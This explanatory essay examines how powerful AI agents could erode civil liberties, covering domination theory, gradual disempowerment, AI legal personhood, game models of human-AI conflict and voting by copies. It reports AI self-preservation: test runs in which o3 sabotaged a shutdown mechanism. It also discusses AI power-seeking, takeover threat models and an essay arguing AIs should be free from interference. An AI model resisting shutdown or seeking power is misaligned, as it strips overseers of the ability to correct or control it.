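# Protecting Civil Liberties Against Powerful AI Agents, and When to Act on Distant Threats

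## Civil liberties and how non-human agents could erode them

Civil liberties protect people against power. They include free speech, privacy, freedom of religion and assembly, property, the vote, and due process, which is the right to a fair procedure before an authority takes away someone's freedom or goods. Together they secure personal autonomy, which is the ability to form and act on one's own aims without being controlled or manipulated by others. People won most of these protections from human rulers. These protections work partly because a king or a police chief has one body, acts at about the speed of everyone else, needs thousands of others to carry out his orders, and can lose his office or go to prison.

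Software can now act in the world. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, with little or no human direction at each step. The broader term "digital entity" means any software-based agent, present or future, that can pursue goals and act in the world. It includes AI agents and emulated minds, which are hypothetical computer simulations of particular human brains. If digital entities came to hold power comparable to a government's, it is unclear how well existing civil liberties would protect people.

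Nobody has shown that AI agents will erode civil liberties. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) warns against treating such possibilities as established forecasts, since many of the scenarios require capabilities that no system has yet demonstrated or social conditions that may never arise. Protective measures, however, have immediate downsides, so people deciding how to protect freedom also have to decide how early to act.

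### Freedom from interference and freedom from domination

Isaiah Berlin used the term "negative liberty" for the view that people are free to the extent that nobody interferes with their choices. Philip Pettit, the best-known modern defender of the rival republican tradition, defines freedom as the absence of domination. *Digital Domination* (2025) gives his 1996 definition of domination, under which one party dominates another to the extent that it has the capacity to interfere, "with impunity and at will", in certain choices that the other is in a position to make. A powerful party can therefore dominate others without ever interfering in their choices.

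The accounts differ on whether a person enslaved by a kind owner is free. That person may go years without interference but must still keep the owner's goodwill, so Pettit counts them as unfree throughout. The accounts also differ on whether a tax law makes people less free. The law interferes with people, but it need not dominate them if citizens have what Pettit calls "equally shared control" over those in power.

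How we define freedom determines whether a well-behaved digital entity can threaten it. If freedom means non-interference, a system that runs the ministries well and leaves everyone alone takes no freedom away. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, applies Pettit's test and concludes that even a perfectly benevolent superintelligent governor is a source of domination if citizens cannot effectively contest what it does. Rost argues that theories of government assume governors and citizens have roughly comparable minds. To contest a decision, citizens must be able to tell when an interference is arbitrary. If they can neither follow the governor's reasoning nor judge its track record, they cannot effectively contest its decisions, even with a formal right to appeal.

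Rost tests an imagined superintelligent authority with a limited mandate against six conditions: legitimacy, accountability, openness to correction, non-domination, limited scope and resilience. He finds structural failures on four. He thinks better institutional design could perhaps repair limited scope and resilience. He sees no such repair for legitimacy when citizens cannot understand the reasons for a decision, or for non-domination when the gap in capability is permanent, and he calls for new theory on both. He also finds that checks which operate independently in today's institutions start to fail together under such an authority, because each relies on the same human capacity for oversight.

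This is a conceptual argument about a case that does not exist, and its test is strict. A proposal fails if it misses any one of the six conditions, and Rost grants that real institutions such as central banks and constitutional courts do not satisfy them all perfectly. Much also depends on whether citizens could use their own AI systems to check the authority. Defenders of non-interference, including Ian Carter, have a more basic objection. They argue that the probability of interference is what matters, so a power that will almost certainly never interfere barely reduces people's freedom. This objection has less force here than in the case of a human master, because nobody has a long record of how highly capable digital entities behave. Nobody can therefore be confident that the probability of interference is low, and a follower of either account has reason to want control over these entities.

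### Why constitutional rights mostly bind the state

Constitutions mostly set rules for governments. The First Amendment to the US Constitution restrains Congress, and the due process and equal protection clauses of the Fourteenth restrain the states. In the Civil Rights Cases of 1883, the Supreme Court held that the Fourteenth Amendment did not reach racial discrimination by the private owners of inns and theatres. American lawyers call this limit the state action doctrine. The main exception is the Thirteenth Amendment, which bans slavery no matter who practises it.

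Constitutional rights usually bind only the state, and there are decent reasons for this. The state alone can lawfully imprison, tax and conscript, so it is the most dangerous party. Private parties also have liberties. A newspaper that turns down an article is using its press freedom, and a constitutional right to appear in its pages would destroy that freedom. Ordinary statutes on assault, fraud, discrimination and data protection limit private power instead, but these protections are easier to lose because a legislature can usually repeal a statute by simple majority. Some countries give constitutional rights a larger role between private parties. German courts have interpreted private law in the light of basic rights since the Lüth ruling of 1958, and South Africa's constitution of 1996 applies its bill of rights to private persons where the nature of the right allows it.

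Most AI agents today work for companies and individuals rather than governments. If a police force uses an agent to read someone's messages, that person may have a constitutional claim, but if a company does the same, the person usually needs a claim under a statute or contract.

The agent has no legal duties in either case, because it is not a legal person. A legal person is a human being (a natural person) or a body such as a company (a juristic person) that the law treats as able to hold rights and duties. A company can own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name. An AI agent can do none of this, so legal responsibility for what it does has to rest with a person or company.

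### How a digital entity differs from a human power-holder

Finding the person behind an agent is harder than it sounds. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, illustrate this with a story set in 2030. A householder lets an AI assistant speed up a slow internet connection. The assistant launches seventeen copies of itself, which bring in agents from several other companies. Three months later the FBI calls, because the household's network has been using the access points of a defence contractor. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can say which one chose the illegal route, or even how many actors took part. Four differences from a human power-holder are at work here:

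- Copying. Anyone who holds a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) can run many copies, and can start or delete one in moments. A human official takes decades to raise and train.
- Speed. Agents can complete many transactions before a person has read about the first one, whereas courts, elections and inspections take weeks to years.
- Coordination. Human conspirators have to find one another and build trust. Copies of one system may share goals from the outset. They also may not: two copies with different instructions can work against each other, and an outside observer cannot easily tell which case applies.
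- Punishment. Prison works because a person is in one place and minds being there. Deleting one copy is no penalty if other copies carry on with the same goal.

The last difference has a precedent in company law, where jurists long complained that a company had "no soul to be damned, and no body to be kicked". Courts responded by fining companies and jailing managers, but punishment works only if it falls on whatever has the goal. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with two pairs of identical twins. In the first pair, Betty does not care about Anna, so punishing Anna for Betty's crime deters nobody. In the second, each twin is content as long as either gets her way, so Anna will happily confess to everything. Courts have to treat the first pair as two agents and the second as one, and with software they may not know which kind of pair they are dealing with.

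There is a little evidence that this matters for existing systems. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. When the testers told models that the machine held their only copy, resistance rose among those that already resisted. Arbel and colleagues take this to suggest that some models have a kind of self-interested concern for their copies. The evidence is weak, since small changes in wording affected the results and the models date from 2025.

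Some differences put the digital entity at a disadvantage. It needs chips and electricity, which somebody owns and can switch off, and its operators can record what it does far more completely than anyone can record a human official's thoughts. How long these disadvantages last depends partly on who is able to switch it off.

### Three routes to lost liberty

A digital entity could seize power itself. More resources, continued operation and freedom from correction would help a highly capable system achieve almost any goal, so it could have reason to seek them even if it were not conscious and did not hate people. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that this argument is conditional and does not imply that every capable system must seek power.

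A small group of people could use AI to seize power. In this case the AI would work as intended, and the danger would come from the people giving it orders. Coups have always needed soldiers, clerks and engineers, any of whom might refuse, but a coup that relied on AI would need far fewer of them.

Even without a seizure of power, institutions could stop needing people and then gradually stop serving them. This is called gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence as AI replaces them step by step in the economy, culture and the state.

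A safeguard against one of these threats may not help against another. Training agents to reliably obey their operators helps prevent rebellion, but it makes a general who commands an army of such agents more dangerous. Neither that training nor a ban on coups would affect the slow replacement of workers by cheaper machines, in which every step may be legal and popular.

### Gradual disempowerment, step by step

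Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe the slow route in *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025). They argue that economies, cultures and states serve human interests for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, buying and protesting. These systems also need human work and judgment, so they have to keep people alive, reasonably capable and reasonably willing. Machines that outcompete people at nearly everything would end that need, and Kulveit and colleagues expect people's deliberate influence to weaken as a result.

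The process begins in the economy. A firm replaces workers because the machine is cheaper, and its competitors follow or lose business. As wages become a smaller share of total income, workers' spending has less influence on what firms produce. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) adds that workers' savings help pay for further automation. The paper defines "breakaway" as the point at which the saving generated by physical capital and artificial labour covers all the investment that continued automation requires. Beyond that point, the economy can do without people as financiers as well as workers. The model is theoretical, and the definition alone gives no reason to expect breakaway by any particular date.

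AI systems are also changing culture by producing a growing share of entertainment, news, advice and companionship. In the past, a set of beliefs that left its followers unable to work or survive tended to die out with them. Once human work no longer matters to anyone's success, that limit disappears, and ideas that are bad for people can spread without making the groups that hold them less competitive. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay that rejects much of the paper, accepts this point.

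The state also changes when it relies on AI companies for revenue and on machines for force. Politicians still sign the laws, but they ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean. Officials may come to see human decisions as a source of delay or a security risk.

Each of these changes makes the others harder to stop. Owners of AI systems can spend their growing income on lobbying and media. A government that depends on those owners' taxes has reason to treat them leniently. Voters who have grown fond of AI companions or used to AI advice may see no reason to demand limits. People normally use one system to repair another. For example, they vote for a law that restrains a company, or use a free press to expose a minister. If all three systems weaken together, so does people's ability to repair them, much as Rost's institutional checks fail together.

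The liberties could remain in law, and people could still speak, sue and vote, but fewer of those who hold power would need to respond. This change would amount to lock-in, a state that is very hard to reverse, only if people also lost the means to undo it. Sienicki and Sienicki count disempowerment as permanent when humanity has lost both its meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation and every realistic way to regain it, which could happen amid material prosperity. Delegation alone does not meet that standard, because people who hand work to machines may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the machines, and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

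The weak part of the case is how strong the pressures are. Competition between firms is real, but Kulveit and colleagues do not measure how strongly it would work against human interests in any particular matter. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* fairly criticizes the discussion as too abstract and asks for concrete cases, such as an economy that has a strong incentive to stop growing food.

### Did rulers grant liberties because they needed people?

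The slow route depends on the historical claim that rulers granted liberties partly because they needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that powerful actors care about ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits and affect who stays in power, through votes or credible threats. A state that relies on productive citizens builds schools, runs courts that protect property and lets information flow, since all of this raises output. These also help citizens make demands. On the role of war, Drago and Laine cite work by McInnes and colleagues on ancient armies. Bronze was so scarce that a small chariot-riding elite could dominate the battlefield, whereas iron could arm much of the population, after which power spread out and economic inequality fell.

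If AI does the work and the fighting, rulers have less reason to make these investments. Drago and Laine call this the intelligence curse, after the resource curse, in which countries with abundant oil or minerals tend to have poorer citizens and worse government than countries with varied economies. Their starkest example is the Democratic Republic of Congo, which has more than $24 trillion in untapped minerals and where an estimated 73.5 percent of people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. War and misrule there have many causes, so this example alone is weak evidence.

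The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income, slightly above $8,000 per person, and each had a single autocrat from the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by arguing that rulers who face a credible threat of revolt buy off their people with welfare. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), which also uses the resource curse to argue about AI, therefore overstates the case when it lists Oman among countries where most citizens live in abject poverty.

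Oman's record, however, concerns health, not liberty. Omanis got clinics from a sultan they could not vote out, so their position was close to that of Pettit's slave with the kind master.

Norway is the better counter-example, since its people share in the oil wealth and still have the vote. Its oil fund holds over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 per person. But Norway had a stable democracy, honest officials and working courts before it found oil. Drago and Laine also cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but that states that were already relatively democratic did not. This suggests that institutions can withstand the incentive if they are in place first.

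The dependence premise is weaker than its simplest statements imply. Feudal lords depended on peasant labour but granted peasants very few liberties, so need alone does not produce liberty. It seems to have mattered more whether the people a ruler needed could leave, refuse or produce more when free. Drago and Laine themselves name Enlightenment ideas and growing wealth as further causes. Most retired people in democracies do no paid work yet keep all their rights, partly because they vote. The premise supports a claim about pressure on institutions over generations, but it gives little reason to expect liberties to vanish soon after wages do.

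Drago and Laine think the pressure from AI would exceed that from oil, because oil runs out and oil states still need people to staff the army and the bureaucracy. They also doubt that the threat of revolt would still restrain a state with AI surveillance and cheap autonomous drones. They propose watching where states get their money. Corporate taxes made up 11.5 percent of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil supplies about 30 percent of state revenue in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. If taxes on AI companies rose towards those shares of revenue in rich democracies, Drago and Laine would see it as a sign that the curse was taking hold.

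### The objection from votes and capital

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes the strongest published case against the claim that people as a whole would lose control to AI systems. It accepts that human wages may disappear, but argues that people would still own the capital. If AI systems earn no wages, all income comes from capital and goes to people. If they do earn wages, competition from cheap new copies may drive those wages down to running costs, and voters can tax any wages above that at more than 50%. People with money would remain the buyers of culture, so they would shape what AI systems produce. The few dozen people who lead the most powerful states and AI companies would have truthful AI advisers to warn them if they were about to lose power.

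This last step assumes that someone has solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the aims that people intend. On that assumption, the essay's rough guess is that the disempowerment of everyone is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. For the political half of the objection, Arbel and colleagues argue that people keep the vote and can use it to bar AI from critical sectors, license it or redistribute its earnings.

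Millidge, in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, uses history to argue that owning capital will not keep humans in power. Before the Industrial Revolution, landowning aristocrats held most of the capital and ran most governments. Within one or two centuries they had become minor players, even though industry needed enormous investment, which they were well placed to provide. One reason he gives is that the valuable form of capital changed from land to factories, and owning land did not bring ownership of factories. Spreading investments across the whole economy would not have saved the aristocrats either, because most of the growth went to new firms that outsiders could not easily buy into. Owners also could not capture all the value that others created with their money, because nobody could predict where it would arise. Millidge argues that independent AI agents would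 likewise keep some of the surplus and compound it.

Readers of the essay disputed the example. One pointed out that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Another answered that hardly any of the old landowning class now lives off rents. Both can be right, since a class can stay comfortable after it loses power. A third reader raised what looks like the central point, that the analogy fails if AI systems reliably serve their owners, because the aristocrats never had industrialists and workers who were wholly devoted to enriching them. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, conceded in an interview with Robert Wiblin that he has no decisive argument for why humans could not collect some small rent forever, but he thinks they would be very vulnerable while they did so.

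*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that *some* humans would stay in charge, but it grants that only a small fraction of people would own significant capital, predicts a strong concentration of economic power, and agrees that states would lose much of their incentive to look after citizens. A person with no wage and no shares would still have a vote, but it would count only while the people who control the AIs honour the result. The objection is therefore a reason to think that humanity as a whole is less likely to lose control, if alignment works, but not that most people are much less exposed to domination.

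### Three meanings of "acting now"

The same essay argues that work on takeovers and coups is urgent because they may be unstoppable by the time they are visible. Most work on gradual disempowerment can wait, it argues, because the process would be slow enough for people to study, and they could use powerful AI to help them respond. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* reaches the opposite conclusion from similar premises. It proposes a tax on AI use, measured in tokens, the units of text that models process, and urges governments to pass it before they lose their incentive to care. Norway's history gives some support to acting early, but a legislature that does so has to write rules for an economy it has not yet seen.

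They are partly talking about different things, because "acting now" can mean at least three.

Research means finding out which of these mechanisms are real and how to detect them. For example, researchers could measure where state revenue comes from or test whether people can still contest an AI system's decisions. This work requires money and skilled people's time, but it doesn't restrict anyone.

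Preparing institutions means building the capacity to act later. Governments could set up a register that links AI agents to responsible owners, train judges and inspectors, or draft laws in advance. This costs more, and new offices gain staff and habits that remain after the need for them has passed, but most of these steps can be reversed.

Binding restrictions such as taxes, licences and bans change what people may do today, including people who would never have caused any harm. If the threat turns out to be unreal, those people will have been restricted for no benefit. Someone can therefore favour research and preparation while opposing every restriction proposed. Evidence that justifies a register of AI agents may be much too weak to justify a tax on all of them.

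## Should AI systems have legal standing?

A registered AI agent is still somebody's property. A more basic question is whether some digital entities should have rights and duties of their own. In this debate, "standing" means being a legal person, though lawyers often use the word for the right to bring a particular case. Every right an AI system held would limit what people could lawfully do to it. Legal personhood might also give people a party they could bargain with, sue or fine.

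In *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992), the American law professor Lawrence Solum asked whether an AI could legally serve as a trustee in its own name, managing property for someone else's benefit. To the objection that a program could not pay for its mistakes, he answered that it could carry insurance. He also considered an AI that claimed constitutional rights for its own sake, and doubted that anyone could settle such a claim in the abstract. But if the AI behaved like a person, and cognitive science found that processes similar to those of the human mind produced the behaviour, he thought people would have very good reason to treat it as a person.

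Solum's two cases match the two existing kinds of legal person. Natural persons have rights because of what they are, and juristic persons have them because the arrangement is useful. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) notes that the idea of juristic persons is traditionally credited to Pope Innocent IV, whose 1250 commentary explained how a monastery could hold certain rights although it had no soul.

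Legislators can grant AI systems some legal rights without granting them all. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can separate. The Future of Life Institute's *Should AIs be people too* distinguishes a "thin" version of personhood, which covers owning property, making contracts and suing or being sued, from a "thick" version that adds political rights such as the vote and free speech. Most of what follows depends on this distinction.

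Proposals also differ in their aims. Preventive proposals seek to stop digital entities with a claim to rights from being built, or to deny them legal personhood. Integrative proposals assume such entities will exist anyway and seek a legal status for them that would let them and people live together.

### The case for denying it

Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist, and Anthony Aguirre, the president of the Future of Life Institute, make the fullest recent case for prevention. They first argue that human rights rest on each person being one enduring subject of experiences, which can be good or bad for that person. They think current neural networks are unlikely to be conscious, given their architecture. Even if these systems were conscious in some way, they argue, it would be the wrong kind of consciousness to support rights, because it would not belong to a single, lasting self.

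If today's AI systems are not conscious, denying them rights wrongs nobody, which removes the main moral objection to doing so. But this does not show that denying them rights makes people freer. A lack of consciousness also does not rule out legal personhood, since companies are not conscious and hold many rights. And a conscious system could still be dangerous.

Their point about swarms matters more in practice. A right needs a holder, and frontier systems increasingly run as many short-lived copies. Suppose an agent starts 500 copies of itself for an afternoon's work and then closes 499 of them. If each copy is a person with a right to exist, 499 people have been killed, but if the person is the set of weights, nothing has happened to it. A court would have to decide what counts as the person before it could apply any right, and it would face the same problem with duties, as Arbel and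 colleagues found when they asked whom to punish.

Hoel and Aguirre's third argument is that AI rights inherently mean loss of control, because the purpose of rights is freedom from control (Hoel 2026, *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”*). They also expect a small grant of rights to expand, because people sympathise with a chatbot far more readily than with a company, and because an AI system, unlike a river or a monastery, can argue its own case to millions of people at once.

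The first half of this claim is nearly a matter of definition, but the second half is a prediction, and the record of companies is mixed evidence for it. Companies have owned property for centuries without getting a vote in national elections. But they did gain the right to spend money on American elections, from courts rather than from a legislature that had weighed the question. *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally* (Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale, 2024) argues that machines are not the kind of thing that can have rights at all, and that robot rights would resemble corporate rights, which have often undermined elections and the rights of workers and consumers.

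Denying AI systems legal standing becomes much harder to defend if some turn out to be conscious. Hoel and Aguirre therefore recommend "qualiaphobic" AI, meaning neural networks with as little capacity for consciousness as possible. *Anima, Bicameral*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, identifies three rough plans for achieving this and serious problems with each. The first is to prove that networks without internal feedback are not conscious, which would require a method for proving that a system lacks consciousness. The second is to remove the features that resemble consciousness, but this may damage the system's ability to reason over several steps, and the network tends to redevelop those features elsewhere. The third is to turn the network into something like a lookup table, which seems to sacrifice shallowness, manageable size or ability. For now, the preventive approach has to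 rely on law because no engineering method would remove the moral doubt.

### Machine companies with empty pockets

An AI system might not need anyone to grant it personhood. *Human Indignity* (2018) describes legal writing on how software could get the powers of a legal person under existing law by being put in charge of a limited liability company. In law professor Shawn Bayern's method, a human founder writes rules that bind the company to follow a program's decisions, then leaves the company with no members. Courts have barely tested this method.

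Hoel and Aguirre's fourth argument is that companies run by AI would make the workaround routine. They report that Delaware is exploring an LLC-like entity run entirely by an AI agent. Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026) describes a proposal by Argentina's president for companies that need no human shareholders. Companies have many of the rights that people have, and an AI that ran one could use all of the company's rights, including the right to pay for political campaigns, without anyone having decided that an AI should have them.

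A second problem with such companies is that, under limited liability, the people they harm can usually collect only what the company owns. Suppose an AI-run company holds $10,000 and considers a project that earns $100,000 but has a one percent chance of doing $50 million of damage. The expected damage is $500,000, five times the gain, so the project should not go ahead. But the company can lose at most its $10,000 and the $100,000 it earns, so its own expected loss is only $1,100. A company that cares only about its own balance will take the risk. If the damage occurs, people whose savings or private records were destroyed would win in court but collect almost nothing.

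Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, and it exists for human-run companies too. It is worse here because an AI can't be sent to prison for emptying the company before a lawsuit, as a human director can, and because it could move assets between a hundred shell companies before a judge had read the complaint. The standard remedies are minimum capital, compulsory insurance and rules that let victims recover damages from the people behind the company. In the example, an insurer that understood the project would charge at least $500,000 for full cover, and the project would not go ahead. But insurance requires an insurer that can estimate the risk, and the last remedy requires somebody behind the company. That is why Hoel and Aguirre want natural persons to keep control, every AI to be registered, and its decisions to be recorded in a form that a court can read.

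So Solum's answer about insurance still holds up, provided that the law makes cover compulsory before the entity starts to trade.

### Why both sides attack when AIs have no rights

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, reach a different conclusion by asking what a capable AI would do if it had nothing to lose. Their argument covers systems whose goals conflict with ours, that can plan strategically, and that have "moderate" power, by which they mean roughly human-level with wide margins on either side. People can switch off anything weaker. A much stronger system might not need or fear us, so law would hardly affect it.

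Under current law, an AI system belongs to the company that made it. The company wants all the value the system can produce, so it has strong reason to shut down or retrain a system whose goals only partly match the company's, and police and courts would help it do so. A system that expects this has reason to attack first, targeting both the company and everyone who would help it. The public therefore bears much of the risk of retaliation for a shutdown that benefits one company.

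Salib and Goldstein model this as a two-player game. "Attack" means trying to disempower the other side permanently, which for humans includes shutting down or retraining the AI. "Ignore" means pursuing one's own goals. Each cell lists the humans' payoff first.

| | AIs attack | AIs ignore |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| Humans ignore | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If the AIs attack, humans get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If the AIs ignore humans, humans get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Attacking is better for humans in both cases, and since the table is symmetric, the same is true for the AIs. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although peace would have given them 3,000 each. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player's best move leads to a result that is worse for both than peace.

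Only the order of the payoffs matters, and it follows from four assumptions: a successful attacker gains the loser's resources, attacking uses up resources, attacking is better than being attacked, and mutual attack destroys the most. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games are possible, and say they chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape. They also treat all humans as one player and all AIs as another. They defend treating AIs this way by arguing that identical copies with identical goals may act as one. Treating humans this way is more doubtful, because the company that decides on the shutdown and the public that suffers the retaliation have quite different payoffs.

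Two obvious legal fixes fail in this model. Imposing duties on AIs does nothing, because a system that already expects to be deleted can't be threatened with much worse. Granting only protective rights, such as a right against arbitrary shutdown, fails because humans can't credibly promise to keep honouring those rights once the system becomes more capable. Such rights also make one side better off only by making the other worse off, so whether they bring peace depends heavily on the starting payoffs.

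### How property and contracts could change the outcome

Salib and Goldstein propose giving these AIs private-law rights: to make contracts, own property and bring basic claims for harm. Humans and AIs still could not rely on a court to enforce a peace treaty, because after a breach there would be nobody left to sue, but they could make ordinary bargains. People might give an AI computing power to use for its own goals in return for a cure for a disease. Each bargain would leave both sides a little better off, and a war would end all future bargains. The proposal includes property rights because a contract is useless to a party that can't keep what it earns.

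Their numbers can also be used to calculate how much trade the argument needs. Let *T* be the value to each side of all the trade it can expect if both stay peaceful. Peace is now worth 3,000 + *T* to each side, while a surprise attack on a peaceful opponent is still worth 5,000 to the attacker. Peace is therefore stable only if *T* is greater than 2,000. If trade brings each side 100 a year and future gains lose 5 percent of their value for each year of waiting, *T* is 2,000, exactly at the threshold. If each side instead thinks there is a 20 percent chance each year that trade will end, *T* falls to 500 and both go back to attacking.

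Even when *T* is large, mutual attack remains an equilibrium alongside peace, because a side that expects an attack still gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring. Each side will keep the peace only if it thinks the other is likely enough to do the same. With these payoffs, the required probability is 1,000 / (*T* − 1,000). If *T* is 3,000, each side must think peace at least 50 percent likely, and if *T* is 11,000, 10 percent is enough. Rights would therefore make peace possible, but only if the two sides trust each other. That is a real improvement, though a smaller one than "rights bring peace" suggests. Salib and Goldstein also give law a second role here, as a visible rule around which both sides can coordinate.

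Private-law rights would also make duties enforceable. An AI with property can pay a fine, and an AI with contracts has a future to lose. For human liberty, I'd count this as—

at least potentially—the most useful part of the proposal, because a person whom an AI has harmed would have someone to sue who could actually pay.

One serious worry is that an AI could trade peacefully while it is weak, save its earnings and attack once it is strong. Salib and Goldstein reply that where these rights have any effect, the expected effect is beneficial. But a system that expects to gain power quickly has less reason to value future trade, so *T* would be smallest in the most dangerous cases. Another serious worry is that the model deals only with AIs that pursue their own goals, and offers no protection against a small group of people who use obedient AI to seize power.

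### Would people still be worth trading with?

If people have nothing to sell, *T* is zero for the AIs and the argument fails. Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour an AI can design 100 drug candidates or do 10 repairs, while a person can do one repair and almost no design work. In the time the AI takes to do one repair, it could design 10 drug candidates, so it gains by paying a person anything worth less than those 10 candidates to do the repair.

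This holds only as long as the AI's time is scarce. If another copy costs $2 an hour in chips and electricity, its ten repairs cost 20 cents each, and nobody will pay a person more than 20 cents for the hour it takes to make one. Trade is still possible, as the theory predicts, but no one can live on it. People also use land, water and energy, and an AI deciding whether to attack would compare the value of human work with the value of those resources, which the theory of comparative advantage doesn't cover.

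Recent economic models disagree about how this would end:

- *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) has human advantage retreating into two shrinking areas: physical work, and work whose results are hard to measure. It calls people's remaining edge in situations with unknowable odds "strictly provisional".
- *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (2026) looks at the other side of the bargain. In its model, if some agents are much more powerful than the rest, they bring the weaker agents no economic benefit in any equilibrium. *T* would then be zero for humans, who would have no reason to keep the peace either.
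- *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) asks whether a misaligned and acquisitive superintelligence would trade with people or steal from them, and finds more restraint than one might expect.

The last model is the most relevant to liberty because it includes no court or police force to restrain the AI. If people can move between rival AIs, a local AI that steals too much drives them away and loses future income. If people are trapped, the AI takes some but not all of what they produce. They can even make theft unprofitable by threatening to produce only enough to survive.

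That threat works only if the superintelligence wants what people produce. The model assumes it does, but this is in doubt. The people in the model are safe in roughly the way livestock are, because killing them would be wasteful, but by Pettit's test they are not free.

These models are all theoretical, and small changes in their assumptions change their conclusions. Together, they support private-law rights for AIs during a period in which AIs are capable but computing power is scarce and people still do much that AIs need. They give little support for relying on trade after that. Salib and Goldstein expect the period to last longer than many people think. If it is short, the case for rights depends on whether people use that time to build other protections.

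### Votes for copies

Some writers would go much further than property and contracts. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that AIs forced to fake agreement with human values will become "Rational Monsters" that quietly plan a takeover. It proposes giving AIs a right to modify themselves and protection from any interference they have not consented to. It responds to the objection that companies own these systems by saying that slave-owners made the same argument. *Consider granting AIs freedom* also favours bringing AIs into the legal system over containing them, and would give them self-ownership and many of the rights of adult humans.

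Like Salib and Goldstein, *Against Coercion* predicts that a trapped system will hide its aims. But a right against all interference would also protect a system with harmful aims, and people would have no power to correct it when they discovered the problem. The argument depends on AIs becoming well-disposed once they are free, and there is no evidence yet that they would.

Giving AI systems political rights raises a problem that doesn't depend on anyone's intentions. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman point out that democratic norms assume people can't multiply quickly. If a country has 10 million human voters and one digital voter, and the digital voter and all its copies each copy themselves once a day, there will be about 1 million digital voters after 20 days, just over 9 percent of the electorate. After 23 days there will be 8.4 million,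 still fewer than the human voters. After 24 days there will be 16.8 million, who could outvote humans in every later election. In a country with 100 million human voters, humans would lose their majority only three days later than that.

No real system could double at that rate for long, because each copy needs hardware. But slower copying would lead to the same outcome, and it would give people an incentive to make copies, since anyone who can pay for the hardware can buy an election by creating voters. The first beneficiary might therefore be a human billionaire or a ruling party.

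Bostrom and Shulman conclude that some familiar norms would have to change. A society could restrict the copying of AI systems or change how it allocates votes. There are several ways to change vote allocation, and some are better than others.

A waiting period, like the 18 years that human children wait, would only delay the problem, because the copies made in the first 24 days would all reach voting age within a month of each other. *Debatable AI Persons* lists credence-weighted rights among five options for systems that may or may not deserve full rights. Under this option, each AI's vote would be weighted by the probability that it is a person, but exponential growth would overcome any fixed discount. If each copy counted for a hundredth of a vote, the humans in the example would be outnumbered on day 30 instead of day 24.

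If all copies of one entity share a single vote, making more copies adds no voting power. This rule fails if a developer can train a million slightly different systems and register each as a new individual. If copies can be people, the rule would also be unjust to those that had lived apart for years and become different people. Capping the total share of votes that digital entities can hold is cruder but safer.

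The same arithmetic applies to anything that each person gets once, such as a public comment on a proposed law, a place in the queue at court or a claim to welfare. It does not apply to property, because if an entity with $100 splits into a hundred copies, each copy has a dollar. This is a good reason to treat private-law rights and political rights separately, and Salib and Goldstein think the political ones are probably unnecessary for safety. The two can't be fully separated, though, because an AI that can own property can pay for advertising and lobbying. A society that grants AIs only private-law rights therefore also has to decide whether to bar AI money from politics.

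### Could people still switch it off?

The most common objection to AI rights is that they would make it illegal to shut an AI down. The Hans India's *AI Rights Debate* reports that Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, compares granting such rights to giving citizenship to hostile extraterrestrials. He points out that current models already show signs of self-preservation in experiments. The objection applies mainly to natural personhood. A court can dissolve a company, so an AI with only a company's rights would have no absolute right to continue existing.

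Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, consider the hardest case, in which some future AIs are natural persons with something like an absolute right to continued existence, and ask what US law would then allow. Their answer depends on the difference between a kill switch, which permanently deletes the system, and an off-switch, which suspends it and stores its weights and current state so that someone can restart it where it stopped.

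When rights conflict, courts ask how important each interest is and whether a milder measure would suffice. Here the AI's interest in continuing to exist conflicts with the human right to protection from catastrophic harm. Deletion destroys the AI's interest and is rarely necessary if suspension would remove the danger. Suspension preserves the AI's existence, and Alexander and Simon find that the relevant principles would permit it in almost every scenario that matters for safety. For due process, they propose periodic or continual safety review, possibly by a trusted AI system such as Bengio's proposed "Scientist AI".

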